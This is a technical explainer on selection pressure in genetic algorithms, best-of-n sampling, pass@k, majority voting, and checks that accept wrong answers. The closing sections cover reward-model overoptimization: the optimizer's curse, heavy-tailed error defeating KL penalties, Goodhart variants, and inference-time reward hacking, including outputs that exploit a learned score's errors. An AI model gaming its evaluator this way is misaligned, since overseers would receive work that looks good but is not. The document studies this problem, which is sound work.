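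| Top tenth | 1.75 | 17% | 2 | 90% | 90% |

The older figures are still right for one way of drawing candidates, stochastic universal sampling, which James Baker proposed in 1987. It spins the roulette wheel once with n evenly spaced pointers, so a candidate with an expected count of 1.4 copies always gets one or two. With this method, linear ranking at β = 2 loses 25% of candidates per round, as Blickle and Thiele's formula predicts, and the selection pressure is the same as with separate spins.

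Two rules with the same intensity can also differ in how much variety they leave. Truncation that keeps the top 65% of candidates has about the same intensity as a two-candidate tournament, but it leaves 46% of the score variance, compared with 68% for the tournament. Stillwell notes the same pattern across a range of settings. Unlike truncation, the tournament gives weak candidates a small chance of being selected.

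Under exponential ranking with a fixed c, enlarging the population preserves little extra variety. With c at 0.9, Motoki calculates a loss of 58% of candidates per round in a population of 50 and 95% in a population of 1,000, which leaves about 21 and 50 parents respectively. A rule that always draws from the best five programs, such as one of those Leleu and colleagues compare, is more restrictive still, since it never leaves more than five parents, however large the population.

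### Fast gains and early stalls

Suppose the generator adds nothing new, so the search can only copy 100 candidates with normally distributed scores. Keeping the top tenth raises the mean by about 1.75 standard deviations in the first round. After the second round, copies of the best candidate fill the population, so the mean is about 2.5 standard deviations above its starting value and further selection can't raise it. With two-candidate tournaments, the total gain is only 0.56 standard deviations after one round, 1.03 after two and 1.42 after three, and it takes about nine rounds to reach the same level.

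With a working generator, the slower rule has a big advantage because it supplies many different parents for most of those nine rounds. The faster rule supplies just one from the second round on, so any further progress has to start from that parent. Losing variety before the search has found a good solution is called premature convergence. The greedy rule in the number-set example caused it in a single step.

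Premature convergence can also affect one part of a candidate at a time. Goldberg and Deb describe how the parts with the largest effect on the score settle first. Meanwhile, a part with a small effect can settle on its worse version, either because candidates with that version also had something valuable or by chance. Once the better version has disappeared, only mutation can bring it back. This may be quick for a single element, but the wait grows exponentially with the number of elements that must change together.

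Very weak pressure has a different problem, because random draws alone also remove variety, an effect biologists call genetic drift. In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) gave every candidate the same score, switched off mutation and crossover, and ran roulette-wheel selection until all the candidates were identical. This took about 205 rounds on average with 100 candidates and 818 with 400. Proportionate selection's takeover time for 100 candidates is 460 rounds, but chance alone would typically make the population uniform in less than half that time.

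Small advantages therefore often make little difference. If one candidate scores 101 and 99 others score 100, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the better candidate a 2.3% chance of taking over under proportionate selection, compared with 1% for a candidate with no advantage. Under two-candidate tournaments, its chance is about 80%. When it fails, the cause is mostly bad luck in the first few rounds, while there are still few copies of it, and elitism removes that risk.

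The way a selection rule draws candidates also affects how quickly drift makes the population uniform. Gulayeva and colleagues tested tournaments in which each candidate enters exactly two contests per round. With 100 candidates of 10 bits each, drift took about 396 rounds to make the population uniform, compared with 175 under roulette-wheel selection. With equal scores, stochastic universal sampling never made the population uniform, because every candidate got exactly one copy each round.

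### What noisy scores do

A score is noisy if scoring the same candidate twice can give different results, as happens with a randomised simulation. Suppose that the underlying scores have a standard deviation of σ and that the evaluator adds normal noise with a standard deviation of ν. A rank-based rule of intensity I then raises the measured mean by I × √(σ² + ν²), but only a fraction σ²/(σ² + ν²) of that rise is real. The real gain is

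I × σ / √(1 + ν²/σ²).

If the noise is as large as the real differences, two-candidate tournaments gain 0.40 standard deviations per round instead of the 0.56 they would gain without noise. Tournaments of three raise the gain to 0.60, but they increase the loss of diversity from 43% to 50%.

The same square root appears in the convergence times in Sastry and Goldberg (2004), in *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*. For strings of ℓ bits whose score is the number of ones, they estimate that a population with crossover converges in

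(π/2I) × √ℓ × √(1 + ν²/σ²)

rounds. With 100 bits and two-candidate tournaments, that is about 28 rounds without noise and 39 if the noise equals the real differences. The population they recommend grows by the same factor, so the total number of evaluations doubles.

Even with a perfect evaluator, selection can have trouble choosing between two versions of one part, because differences in all the other parts obscure the comparison. Goldberg, Deb and Clark call this collateral noise in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, and derive the population size at which the fitness difference between the two versions is likely to outweigh it.

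A large population averages out some of the noise, because a good part appears in many candidates, each scored separately. Sastry and Goldberg compared a crossover-based genetic algorithm with a method that improves a single candidate one part at a time. The single-candidate method needed fewer evaluations without noise, but with noise it had to score each option many times. The genetic algorithm then needed fewer evaluations, by a margin that grew with the number of parts. Both methods knew in advance how the problem divides into parts, which real searches rarely do.

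Under proportionate selection, noise with an average of zero hardly changes a candidate's expected number of copies, because that number is linear in the score. The noise does make the actual number more variable, which adds to drift. For Boltzmann selection, Rattray and Shapiro show in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning* that normally distributed noise has no effect in an infinite population. The noise multiplies every candidate's weight by a random factor with the same average, and over infinitely many candidates only that average matters. In a finite population, the individual factors also affect selection, and they can be large. A candidate whose noise happens to equal twice the temperature gets 7.4 times the weight of an equally good candidate with no noise.

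Elitism can keep a candidate indefinitely because of one lucky score. Among 100 equally good candidates scored with a noise of 3 points, the highest score will be about 7.5 points too high on average. If the search never scores that candidate again, a new one that is 5 points better will usually lose to it. Scoring the leader again in each round fixes this but requires extra evaluations. However, *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments* compares spending effort on each candidate with testing more candidates, and finds that less accurate evaluations sometimes make the search more efficient.

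*The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* points out that when some candidates' scores vary more than others', the selection rule affects which candidate counts as best. For example, suppose one program always scores 5, while a riskier one scores 12 in 45% of runs and 0 in the rest. The risky program has the higher average, 5.4, so proportionate selection favours it. In a tournament between one copy of each, the steady program wins 55% of the time. In a tournament of ten with five copies of each, a risky copy wins about 95% of the time, because only one of the five needs to score 12.

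Tournaments of two may have no consistent favourite. Suppose program A scores 2, 4 or 9, program B scores 1, 6 or 8, and program C scores 3, 5 or 7, with each program's three scores equally likely. All three programs average 5, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine.

### Raising the pressure over time

A common compromise is to start with weak selection pressure and increase it. The search can then keep many kinds of candidate early on, when little is known about them, and concentrate on the best later. Goldberg and Deb think this "makes some sense" because the most important parts can settle early without much pressure on the rest. They also warn that pressure low enough to protect the least important parts would probably make the search too slow to be practical.

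Designers can raise selection pressure by using larger tournaments, keeping a smaller share of candidates under truncation selection, or lowering the temperature over time under Boltzmann selection. The falling temperature comes from simulated annealing, a search method that works on one candidate and accepts fewer and fewer changes that make it worse.

Some of the cooling only keeps the pressure from dropping. Under Boltzmann selection, the intensity is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the temperature. If the standard deviation shrinks from 10 to 2 as the population improves, a constant temperature of 10 lets the intensity fall from 1.0 to 0.2, and the temperature has to drop to 2 to keep it at 1.0. Proportionate selection without rescaling tends to reverse the recommended schedule, with strong pressure early, when one candidate may be far ahead, and weak pressure once the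 scores are close.

The alternative is to select strongly from the start and rely on mutation to restore whatever is lost. Goldberg and Deb believe that Genitor works this way, and that it suits easy problems in which small changes can recover the missing parts. They wrote in 1991 that a general answer to how to select had yet to be found. Their argument for raising selection pressure over time is mostly theoretical, and how fast to raise it depends on the problem.

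### Where the formulas stop applying

The intensities in the table assume normal scores, and many evaluators don't produce them. With a pass-or-fail check that 10% of candidates pass, a two-candidate tournament raises the pass rate to 19%, an increase of 0.3 standard deviations, which is about half the intensity for normal scores. If only 1% pass, the intensity is 0.1, because most tournaments are between two failures and the rule picks one at random. Program searches in which many children crash or tie are often closer to this case than to the normal one.

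Truncation cuts off one side of the distribution, so even scores that start out normal don't stay normal. Multiplying 0.80 by the number of rounds therefore overstates the total gain, unless the generator restores the original spread each round.

Takeover time does not account for the generator. If copying is unreliable, even a trait that wins every contest may never spread to the whole population. Goldberg and Deb say that a real genetic algorithm will not find the best possible candidate in the time their formulas give, because the formulas describe picking the best from a fixed set. They suggest using takeover time as a rough guide to how long a search can run before it depends mainly on mutation for anything new.

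If a search keeps every program in an archive, a loss of 43% means only that 43% of the programs had no children in that round. They can still become parents later.

The convergence formula also assumes that the score is a sum of separate parts, so that every improvement leads towards the best solution. Stillwell objects that a score measures how good a candidate is now, whereas the search needs a measure of how far it is from a solution. In the number-set example, the set 1, 2, 4, 5 outscored 2, 4, 8, but only the second could grow into a set of five. Jones and Forrest measured the correlation between score and distance from the solution on test problems with known solutions, and could often predict from it how well a genetic algorithm would do. Nobody can calculate that correlation in advance for a problem whose solution is unknown. A strong selection rule favours high-scoring candidates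 just as strongly when they lead to a dead end.

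## Choosing one answer from many samples

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n outputs and stops after one round, so only that output's quality matters, not whether it would have led a longer search to a dead end.

### How best-of-n changes the odds

Best-of-n is a single tournament of size n, so the tournament formula also gives each output's chance of winning, with probabilities in place of ranks. Put every output the model can produce in order of score, and assume that no two scores tie. For an output y, let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The chance that y wins is the chance that all n samples score no higher than y, minus the chance that they all score lower:

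F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

For a model with only four possible outputs, the formula gives these results:

| Output | One sample | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 6% | under 0.01% |
| Fair | 30% | 35% | 3% |
| Good | 15% | 40% | 41% |
| Excellent | 5% | 19% | 56% |

An output can win only if the model produces it at least once. If a single sample has probability p of being that output, the chance of seeing it in n samples is at most n × p. Best-of-16 therefore makes an output at most 16 times as likely as it is in a single sample.

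KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one. For best-of-16 in the table, it is 1.70 nats.

There is also a general formula. Suppose every individual output is very improbable, as with long texts. The percentile u of a single sample, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the range. The highest of n percentiles has density n u^(n−1), against a density of 1 for a single sample, so the KL divergence is the average of

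ln(n u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n − 1) ln u.

For the highest of n percentiles, ln u averages −1/n. The result is

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which for n = 16 is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats.

Many papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), but the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. In the table, the true value can't exceed ln 20 (about 3.0 nats) because the model has a one in 20 chance of producing the best output on each sample. The formula passes that limit at 54 samples.

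The error hardly matters for long texts. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With 16 samples and no output more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. A small divergence is desirable because it implies that the model largely keeps its other abilities. With best-of-n, the divergence grows slowly with the number of samples and is at most 5.9 nats for a thousand.

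The benefit also levels off. If n samples compete with one fresh sample and there are no ties, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the best-of-n output wins with probability n/(n + 1). This is 94% for 16 samples and 99% for 100. These wins are judged by the evaluator's score, so the rate is the same even if the evaluator is flawed. Liu, Shi and Sun warn in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that a larger n can make it easier to find outputs that exploit the errors of a learned score.

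### How rare answers come within reach

On a task with right and wrong answers, let p be the probability that a single sample is correct. All k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

This is also called coverage. If p is 1%, 69 samples give an even chance of getting at least one correct answer, and 299 give a 95% chance. If p is 0.01%, the same chances require about 6,900 and 30,000 samples.

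Nobody knows p exactly, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives results that are too low on average. Researchers instead draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include at least one of those:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct samples out of 10, pass@5 comes to 78%, whereas the simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 67%.

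A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so it depends on how difficulty is spread across them. Suppose 10% of a model's samples are correct on every problem in one benchmark, while in another the model always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 10%, but pass@50 is 99.5% on the first benchmark and still 10% on the second. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, show that for a common family of difficulty distributions, the share of unsolved problems eventually falls as k^(−α), where a small α means many very hard problems. At α = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many samples, and at α = 0.25 it takes 16 times as many. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes a related case for reporting the whole curve, because pass@1 and pass@k at high k can move in opposite directions.

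Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the share of problems for which the small model Gemma-2B produced a correct solution rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. All eight models in the Pythia family stayed at zero, so no selection criterion could have found a correct solution among their samples. A Pythia model might still be able to solve some of the problems, because a solution with a probability of 0.03% per sample would be missing from 10,000 samples about 5% of the time.

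### Finding the correct sample

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a correct answer appears anywhere in the pool. A user who wants one answer needs the program to pick it out. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends measuring the two steps separately. The accuracy of the returned answers is

coverage × (chance of picking a correct answer when the pool contains one).

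Brown and colleagues found that the second factor fell as the pool grew. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and chose answers in three ways: majority voting, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to grade outputs), and voting weighted by those scores. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the method that improved most went only from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. Its chance of picking a correct answer when the pool contained one therefore fell from 49% to 42%.

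Most of the new correct answers were rare among thousands of wrong ones, but they weren't necessarily lucky guesses. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the researchers read 105 chains of reasoning that ended in a correct answer and judged over 90% of them valid, so a better evaluator could have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers.

When answers could be checked automatically, the extra coverage translated directly into more solved problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where models fix real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the same tests were used to select a fix and to score it, so a wrong fix that passed them counted as a success. Brown and colleagues also found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code.

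The gap between coverage and voting was still there in 2026. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples per problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the 500 problems of MATH-500. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested selection on hard geometry problems, where the gap widened from 22 percentage points with 8 samples to 31 with 16. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) used a heavily compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B to write programs. They chose a winner by running each program on one set of tests, then scored the winner with tests that had not been used for selection.

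| Source and task | How the answer was chosen | Samples | Coverage | Returned answer correct | Correct when the pool had a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, MATH | voting or reward model | 10,000 | 98% | 41% | 42% |
| Bay and Yearick, MATH-500 | voting | 256 | 88% | 45% | 51% |
| *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* | voting | 16 | 69% | 38% | 55% |
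| Galanti and colleagues, BigCodeBench | supplied tests | 50 | 72% | 63% | 88% |
| Galanti and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | supplied tests | 50 | 35% | 35% | 99% |

The tasks and models differ too much for a ranking, but the pattern fits what Brown and colleagues saw. Selection recovers most of the available correct answers when the candidates can be run on decent tests, and about half when they can't. The Llama and Qwen models here are small, so the percentages don't carry over to the flagship models of 2026.

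Researchers have tried to build better selectors for tasks without tests. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines the verdicts of 33 reward models and language-model judges. The geometry paper tried methods including trained verifiers, critic models and ensembles. Some helped in particular settings, but all remained far below coverage.

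### Majority voting

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most frequent final answer. It needs no evaluator because it uses agreement between samples instead of a score. The term "majority" is slightly misleading, since the winning answer needs only more votes than any other.

Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. If 30% of samples give the correct answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, the correct answer will win a large enough vote. Bay and Yearick found that this is common. On MATH-500, only 20% of problems had a correct answer in more than half the samples, but voting got 45% right.

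Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose 30% of samples are correct, 40% share the same mistake and the rest scatter. Voting is right 30% of the time with one sample, about 11% with 100 and less than 1% with 400, while coverage rises to nearly 100%. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the most likely answer wins whether or not it is correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of this. Voting accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right. On MATH-500, this took about 64 samples.

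Voting can also need many samples when the correct answer is only slightly more likely than the runner-up. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two answers' probabilities. A difference of 10 percentage points requires on the order of 100 samples, and a difference of one point requires on the order of 10,000.

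On a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. The easy problems reach the right answer within a few votes, and further votes only make the wrong answers on hard problems more certain. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites work that observed this rise and fall. It also points out that voting needs answers a program can match reliably. Two correct essays or programs will rarely be identical.

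Several recent results come from tasks where errors tend to repeat. *SSRL* (2025) found that extra votes brought only marginal gains in question answering that depends on factual knowledge, and suggests that the same wrong answers may keep coming up. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers can spread over only a few options. Voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for one family and 65.7% for the other.

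Those percentages are shares of questions, and the overall score need not fall. Voting can lose at most 10 percentage points on a question with 10% correct samples but can gain 40 on one with 60%. Choosing the best number of samples for each question with hindsight would have scored 14 to 17 points above a single sample, though part of that gain is overfitting. The paper's three signals were the level of agreement, the model's entropy (how evenly it spreads its probability), and its confidence in the answer it gave. None of them could separate the questions where voting helps from those where it hurts.

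The geometry results also show that voting is a poor way to collect the rare correct answers that a larger n makes available. When the correct answer appeared once among the samples, voting returned it 5% of the time, while picking the highest-scoring sample returned it 15% of the time. When it appeared three or more times, voting was ahead by 8 points.

### Checks that accept wrong answers

A pass-or-fail check can recognise a rare answer, but it may also let wrong ones through. Let p be the share of samples that are correct, c the share of correct samples that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong samples that it accepts. Out of all samples, pc are correct and accepted, and (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

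pc / [pc + (1 − p)f].

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of samples are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.045), or 69%. If only 1% of samples are correct, the share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or 17%. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but an answer that passes later is no more likely to be correct than one that passes earlier. To raise the share to 90% when 1% of samples are correct, the check would have to accept no more than about one in 900 wrong answers.

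When a check accepts some wrong answers, wrongly rejecting correct ones lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct, as well as requiring more samples. In the 10% case, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers this share from 69% to 53%. Brown and colleagues found wrongful rejections in CodeContests, where the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

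A second check helps if its errors differ from those of the first. Suppose 1% of samples are correct, and each check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is 17% after one check and 80% after a second, independent one. Two sets of tests that both omit empty lists are not independent, because an error on that input passes both.

The share stays fixed only for a single task. Across a set of tasks, the easy ones pass early, and the later attempts go to hard tasks where most passes are wrong. Suppose half the tasks have 80% correct samples and half have 1%, with the same 5% check, and the program returns the first answer that passes:

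| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 3.0% | 37.5 points |
| 2 | 48.6% | 5.4% | 43.2 points |
| 10 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 33.5 points |
| No limit | 57.8% | 42.2% | 15.6 points |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the program should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts take no time or compute.

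Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python tasks that each add many more tests to an older benchmark. They used the older tests to accept or reject programs, and the extended tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed the older tests. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. The older tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

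This limits what a weak model can achieve. If a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up however many samples it draws. For this reason, several models in the study could not match GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct answer a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten. At a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. At higher penalties it could be zero, because an answer was more likely to do harm than good. But the best number varied a lot between models. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives rose slowly with more attempts, so at low penalties more attempts remained worthwhile for much longer. The researchers could not explain the difference. Tasks with poor tests accounted for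 most of the effect.

This limit mostly doesn't apply to proof checkers. A program such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so f is essentially zero and nearly every accepted proof is correct, however rare correct proofs are. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge this, and their argument is about checks like unit tests and language-model judges. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone mistranslates a theorem into Lean, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim.

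### Later tests, and tests that models write

In October 2026, Galanti and colleagues returned to the same two benchmarks, added LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and got a more encouraging result. A Qwen coding model with 7 billion parameters scored 89.4% on HumanEval+ with eight attempts, while the 32-billion-parameter version scored 85.1% with one. On MBPP+ the two scored about the same, at 77.8% and 77.9%. The smaller model was also faster, because a graphics processor can run eight attempts in parallel in much less than eight times the time it needs for one.

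This doesn't refute the ceiling, which applies only when the stronger model is far enough ahead. A 3-billion-parameter model with eight attempts still fell short on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench. The scoring also differs, since Galanti and colleagues count a wrong answer as zero, whereas the advice to stop early came from scoring that penalized wrong answers.

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, but suspected that the gap between weak and strong models might widen if a model wrote the tests too. Galanti and colleagues had a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model write both the programs and the tests. Because the model's tests can be wrong, they chose answers with CodeT, which groups programs that pass the same tests and gives weight to agreement between programs and tests.

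| Benchmark | 7B model, one attempt | 7B, 50 attempts, its own tests | 7B, 50 attempts, supplied tests | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 71.6% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 80.0% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.1% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 46.3% | 53.5% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

The model's own tests were clearly useful, but worse than supplied tests on every benchmark. The difference was largest on BigCodeBench, where the comparison may overstate the advantage of supplied tests. That benchmark has no separate public tests, so the researchers split its one test suite in two, using one part to select answers and the other to score them.

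They then raised the number of attempts to 500 and worked out where the remaining errors came from. Sometimes the model's tests separated correct programs from wrong ones, but CodeT still chose a wrong one. Perfect use of the test results would have gained 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. A larger loss, of 5 to 19 points, came from correct and wrong programs that passed and failed the same tests, so no selection rule based on those results could tell them apart. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of the tasks had no correct program among the 500, so better tests would not have helped on those tasks. Nobody in these studies ran the experiment with a frontier model, which would probably write better tests but might also make the same mistakes in its programs and its tests.

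## What happens when the score is only a proxy for quality

A faulty test either accepts a wrong program or rejects it, but many evaluators give a graded score, and their errors come in every size. Selection then favours outputs that are good and also outputs whose scores are too high. In the simplest model, an output's score U is its true quality V plus an independent error X:

U = V + X.

Suppose that quality (V) and error (X) are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The score, which is their sum, then has a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 scores has an expected value of 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Quality and error each account for half of that on average, so the winner's expected quality is 1.77. A perfect evaluator would have chosen an output with an expected quality of 2.51.

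Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Economists call it the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The effect occurs even when each of the 100 scores is right on average, because choosing the highest score tends to pick one that is too high.

| Samples | Expected score of the winner | Expected quality of the winner |
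|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

In this model, drawing more samples increases both the winner's quality and the amount by which its score overestimates that quality. The overestimate is therefore a reason to distrust the winning score, but not to draw fewer samples. Halving every score corrects the overestimate without changing which sample wins.

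The correction can change the winner if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose output A scores 3.0 with an error standard deviation of 1, and output B scores 2.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing each score by one plus the error variance gives an expected quality of 1.5 for A and 2.0 for B, so B is the better choice. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian corrections of this kind, which require an estimate of how reliable each score is.

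If the score is off by the same amount for every output, the ranking doesn't change, so best-of-n still picks the same output. But the error could change which outputs a program accepts if it uses a fixed cutoff.

### When the largest errors win

More selection keeps helping in the table above because the errors are normally distributed, which makes large ones extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the result can be very different when large errors are more common. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

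Their proof covers a rule that keeps every output above a score threshold, and it assumes that quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected quality of the kept outputs back to that of a random sample. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

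The next table shows three cases in which quality is standard normal, so a random output has an expected quality of 0. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Its typical values are only slightly larger than those of the normal error, but it exceeds 10 about once in 200 outputs. The tail of the exponential error shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each extra point.

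| Share of outputs kept | Quality with normal error | Quality with exponential error | Quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Top 0.01% | 2.80 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A score of 20 most likely comes from a quality of 10 and an error of 10 if the error is normal, but from ordinary quality and an error of nearly 20 if the error is heavy-tailed. Exponential error is the boundary between these cases, where quality levels off as the score rises.

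This weakens a common safeguard, which is to penalise KL divergence from the original model when training a model to raise a score. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, errors above 100 occur in about 1 output in 20,000. Raising that to 1 in 100 adds about 2 points to the average score with a divergence of only 0.04 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above 10,000 from 1 in 200 million to 1 in 10,000 also adds about 2 points, with a divergence of less than 0.001 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards a model can reach any average score at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, without any gain in true quality.

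They then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. So did a smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens, though Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the Llama model was very unlikely to write that string. Training it to do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and raise the average score by roughly 0.02 points.

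This is reassuring, but it covers only two models from 2024 or earlier. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. The encouraging half of the theory also assumes that error and quality are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

They note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case in training. It helps less with best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, so mapping them to the range from 0 to 1 with an increasing function leaves the same output in first place.

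### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains error, and selection picks up the error along with the quality | The winner of 100 scores 3.55 but has a quality of 1.77 |
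| Extremal | The usual link between score and quality breaks down at extreme scores | Longer explanations are better up to a page, but the longest ones ramble |
| Causal | The score goes along with quality without producing it, so raising the score directly doesn't help | Correct programs tend to have more comments, so a generator adds comments to wrong ones |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals learns what the measure rewards and takes advantage of it | A contestant writes answers to suit a known judge's tastes |

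Heavy-tailed independent error still causes regressional failures, but much more damaging ones. Best-of-n is mainly exposed to regressional and extremal failures, because it chooses among existing outputs and can't edit them, for example by adding comments. A loop that edits its survivors is also exposed to causal failures, and repeated editing gives it many chances to find exploits in the evaluator.

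### How the proxy and true quality part

Measuring these failures requires knowing the true quality of outputs, but human ratings are slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they called the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of outputs, used the proxies to select outputs, and checked the gold scores of those selected.

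The proxy score kept rising with more selection, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted the change in gold score with

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

Here α measures the early gain and β measures how fast it wears off, and both depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-16 gains 0.99 points. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples and falls only to 1.20 with 20,000. On a curve like this, nearly all the benefit comes early, and drawing somewhat too many samples reduces the gain only slightly.

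The design lets researchers check huge numbers of outputs, but the gold model is itself an imperfect measure of quality. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, such as overrating confident wording, outputs that benefit from it will count as higher quality.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a more general account. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at percentile u of the proxy's ranking, with u between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile has the density n u^(n−1) used earlier for the KL formula, so the expected true quality is

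f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

The whole effect of best-of-n therefore depends on the shape of r. In their toy example, r(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so true quality rises until about the 92nd percentile of the proxy and then drops to zero at the top. The integral has a simple solution, proportional to

n / [(n + 12)(n + 13)].

If the best possible output has a quality of 1, a single sample has an expected quality of 0.19. This rises to 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples, then falls to 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

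Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that f(n) either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, assuming that the proxy gives no ties and that true quality is bounded and never negative. So f(n) can rise, fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. They link these four regimes to how true quality changes at the two ends of the proxy's ranking.

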